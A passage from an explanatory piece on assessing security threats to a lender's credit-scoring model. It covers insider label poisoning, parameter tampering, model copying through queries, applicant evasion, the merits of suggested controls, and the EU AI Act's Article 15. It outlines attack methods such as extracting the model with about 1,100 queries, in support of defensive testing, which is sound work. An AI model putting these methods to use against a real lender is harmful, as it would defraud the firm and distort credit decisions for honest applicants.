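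Marshall and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about poisoning and called it the greatest security threat in machine learning. They had in mind companies that train on unchecked public data, and the lack of standard ways to detect the attack. Neither ranking is simply wrong, because they assume different things about who can reach the data.

RAND's experts estimated how feasible each method of theft would be for each tier, from 1 to 5. The published scores are what RAND describes as a conceptual centre of expert opinion rather than averages, and RAND rejected claims that recorded cases contradicted. Each score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company, so a lender that faces repeated attempts has to allow for a higher overall chance. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least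 one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Most of those experts regarded insiders as a significant risk and were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

With so little data, assessors often invent precise probabilities. The lender can rely less on such figures by working out how wrong a guess would have to be to change its decision. In the earlier illustration, applicants who misstate a loan's purpose cost £72,000 a year, and a data scientist's backdoor would cost £500,000. The backdoor becomes the larger expected loss only if its yearly probability exceeds 72,000 / 500,000, or 14.4%. The risk manager doesn't have to choose between 1% and 3%, because the applicants come first either way. If reasonable estimates range from 5% to 25%, the lender should treat the order as unsettled and consider which control is cheaper.

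### The finished assessment

The table below gives the result for the lender. The harm estimates are based on its own loan figures, and the likelihoods are in words because no one has the data to estimate them numerically.

| Attacker | Attack and the access it needs | Likelihood and harm | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider: data scientist | Relabels past defaulters so that a friend gets a loan; write access to labels | Few clear cases; £9,200 on average if the friend defaults | A second person approves label changes | Submit 20 false changes and count those that get through |
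| Insider: engineer | Alters the parameter file or the cut-off; write access to either | Recorded in finance; could affect every loan | A program compares live values with approved ones every hour | Alter one value in a full copy of the service and time the alarm |
| Insider: supplier's clerk | Records false outcomes; write access to labels | One anonymous report; makes all scores less accurate | Compare a sample of labels with bank payments | Plant known errors in the sample |
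| Competitor | Copies the model through brokers' accounts; about 1,100 yes-or-no answers | Alleged for language models, no public case in lending; lost customers | Hide scores; compare applications across accounts | Build a copy with the same number of answers |
| Competitor | Pays an employee for the parameter file; one person with read access | Engineers have stolen other trade secrets; the copy is exact | Fewer people with access; alerts on copying | Try to copy the file from accounts that should fail |
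| Outside user: applicant | Misstates the purpose or the years at the address; the form | Probably common, but hard to count; £300 per loan in the illustration | Verify these answers or stop using them | Try every combination on refused applications |
| Outside user: fraudster | Applies in another person's name; stolen identity data | Recorded repeatedly; up to £10,000 per loan | Confirm the application through a contact already on file | Have testers apply with the details of people who consent |

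The insider tests require no machine learning. In the access review meeting, somebody reads out the accounts that can write to the parameter file, and a manager has to justify or remove each one. To test change control, assessors make an unauthorised change in a safe copy of the system and see who notices. Marshall and colleagues also suggest checking whether the lender can return to an earlier version of the model. If the engineers need three weeks to rebuild last month's parameters, an attack will keep costing money for that long after it is discovered.

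A test of whether a competitor could copy the model has to use a realistic number of queries. A consultant who sends a million applications to a private copy of the lender's service will probably reproduce the model, but that is little evidence of what a rival with a hundred accounts could do. Since nobody knows how many queries the rival can send, it makes sense to repeat the test with 100, 1,100 and 10,000 queries to see how many it takes to produce a useful copy.

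The tester should also report how often the copy agrees with the lender on applicants who score near the 8% cut-off, say between 6% and 10%, because overall agreement can be misleading. If 90% of applicants score far from the cut-off, a copy that matches the lender on all of them and guesses on the rest will agree 95% of the time, yet it is useless to a rival who wants the good borrowers just above the cut-off.

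For outside users, the tester changes only the fields an applicant can change. Trying all 1,024 combinations of purpose and years at the address on 500 refused applications means scoring 512,000 versions. If changing the purpose would get 40 of the 500 approved and changing the number of years would get only five approved, the lender should verify the purpose first. The search covers only these two fields, so the lender should also ask its loan officers how they would get a refused friend approved.

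McGraw and colleagues criticize "penetrate and patch", the practice of securing a system by finding and fixing one hole after another. The lender's tests would deserve that criticism if each failure led only to a repair. When 15 of the 20 false labels get through, asking why one person can change labels at all is a better response than just correcting the 15.

### Hall's controls and the honest customer

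The controls in Patrick Hall's O'Reilly essay are practical suggestions that he called tentative. They work much better against some attackers than others, and several affect people who have done nothing wrong.

Hall suggests running the model on employees, consultants and contractors and looking for unusually favourable predictions. This could catch a data scientist who poisoned the model for his own benefit, but it would miss one who did it for a friend outside the company. Employees also have steady jobs, so many will have low risk scores for legitimate reasons. If an honest employee has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, a lender with 300 staff would investigate about three innocent people. The lender would also need records of its employees' debts and missed payments, which most of them would prefer their employer not to see.

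*Version control* keeps a record of every change to a file and who made it. Hall recommends it for the scoring code, and McGraw and colleagues recommend it for data sets. It is probably the most worthwhile measure on the list, since it hardly affects customers. It has to cover the parameters and the cut-off as well as the code, and it has to be out of the engineers' control, because an engineer who administers the record may be able to rewrite it.

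*Query limits* are meant to hinder copying and trial and error. Marshall and colleagues also recommend them, along with a minimum time between requests. The lender would struggle to find a useful limit. A rival with a hundred accounts needs only 11 applications from each, so the lender would have to allow fewer than 11 per account a year to make the copying take longer than a year. Dana, who applies once a month, would reach that limit before the end of the year, and an honest broker with hundreds of clients might reach it in a week. Delaying each answer, another of Hall's ideas, would annoy applicants and make no difference to a rival willing to wait months.

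*Screening for duplicates* is more promising against a rival. Someone searching for the cut-off sends applications that differ in one or two facts, and the lender can look for such groups across all accounts. Honest applicants also produce these groups, for example when a hospital hires thirty nurses in the same month on the same salary, or when a refused applicant corrects a typing error and tries again.

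Hall first proposes sending these cases to a person, which seems right. He also suggests that a lender could later train the model to treat many similar queries as a reason to refuse an application. A competitor could exploit that by submitting a batch of false applications that resemble those from nurses. The lender would then start refusing real nurses, and the competitor could approve them.

A related control flags applications that closely match the training data. It is meant to detect membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a particular record was used in training. At the lender, it would also flag returning customers. Dana's old loan is in the training data, so if she still has the same job and address, her new application will look like such an attempt.

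Hall also recommends keeping a simple, trusted model as a benchmark and sending an application to a person when the two models disagree strongly. This helps against poisoning, hidden rules and some evasion, and it fits Lohn's argument that robustness is most likely to come from redundant components and human oversight around the model. It doesn't help against a stolen identity, because both models would receive the same reliable borrower's data. The benchmark also needs protection, as Hall notes, because an engineer who can write to both models can alter both.

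### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, so the lender would have to meet the Act's requirements for such systems if it offered loans in the EU. Article 15 requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

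The phrase fits a hacker who breaks in, but it fits the lender's attackers badly:

| Attacker | Third party? | Unauthorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | No | Has permission to edit labels, but not for this purpose |
| Credit bureau | Yes | Has permission to supply the data |
| Rival with a broker's account | Yes | Has permission to submit real applications |
| Dana | Yes | Has permission to apply, but not to lie |

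On a narrow reading, the sentence doesn't cover the data scientist, since an employee isn't a third party. A broader reading seems more sensible. The list of attacks that follows doesn't specify who carries them out, and poisoning is often easiest for people with authorised access. The general duty of cybersecurity isn't limited to third parties either. A regulator could reasonably expect a lender to consider its own staff, but a lender that wanted to do the minimum could cite the third-party wording. It would be safer for the assessment to cover everyone in the access table, whichever reading is correct.

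These requirements do not yet apply to the lender. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

### Whether assessments reduce attacks

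Better evidence for these methods would come from comparing the number of attacks on similar firms that did and did not carry out assessments. None of the published methods seems to rest on such a comparison. Bitton and colleagues measured how much their experts agreed, not whether they were right. McGraw and colleagues say that following their principles does not guarantee a secure system.

Even a good comparison could mislead, because an assessment often improves monitoring. Suppose a firm suffers ten attacks a year and notices two. After an assessment, it suffers six and notices five. Attacks have fallen by 40%, but the number recorded has more than doubled. An insurer or regulator who judged the firm by its reported incidents would conclude that the assessment had made security worse.

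The lender can at least measure its own controls. If 15 of 20 false label changes got through before it introduced a second approver and two get through afterwards, the second approver works against changes of that kind. The testers should then have somebody who knows how the approver checks changes attempt the false ones, since a real data scientist at the lender would know that too.
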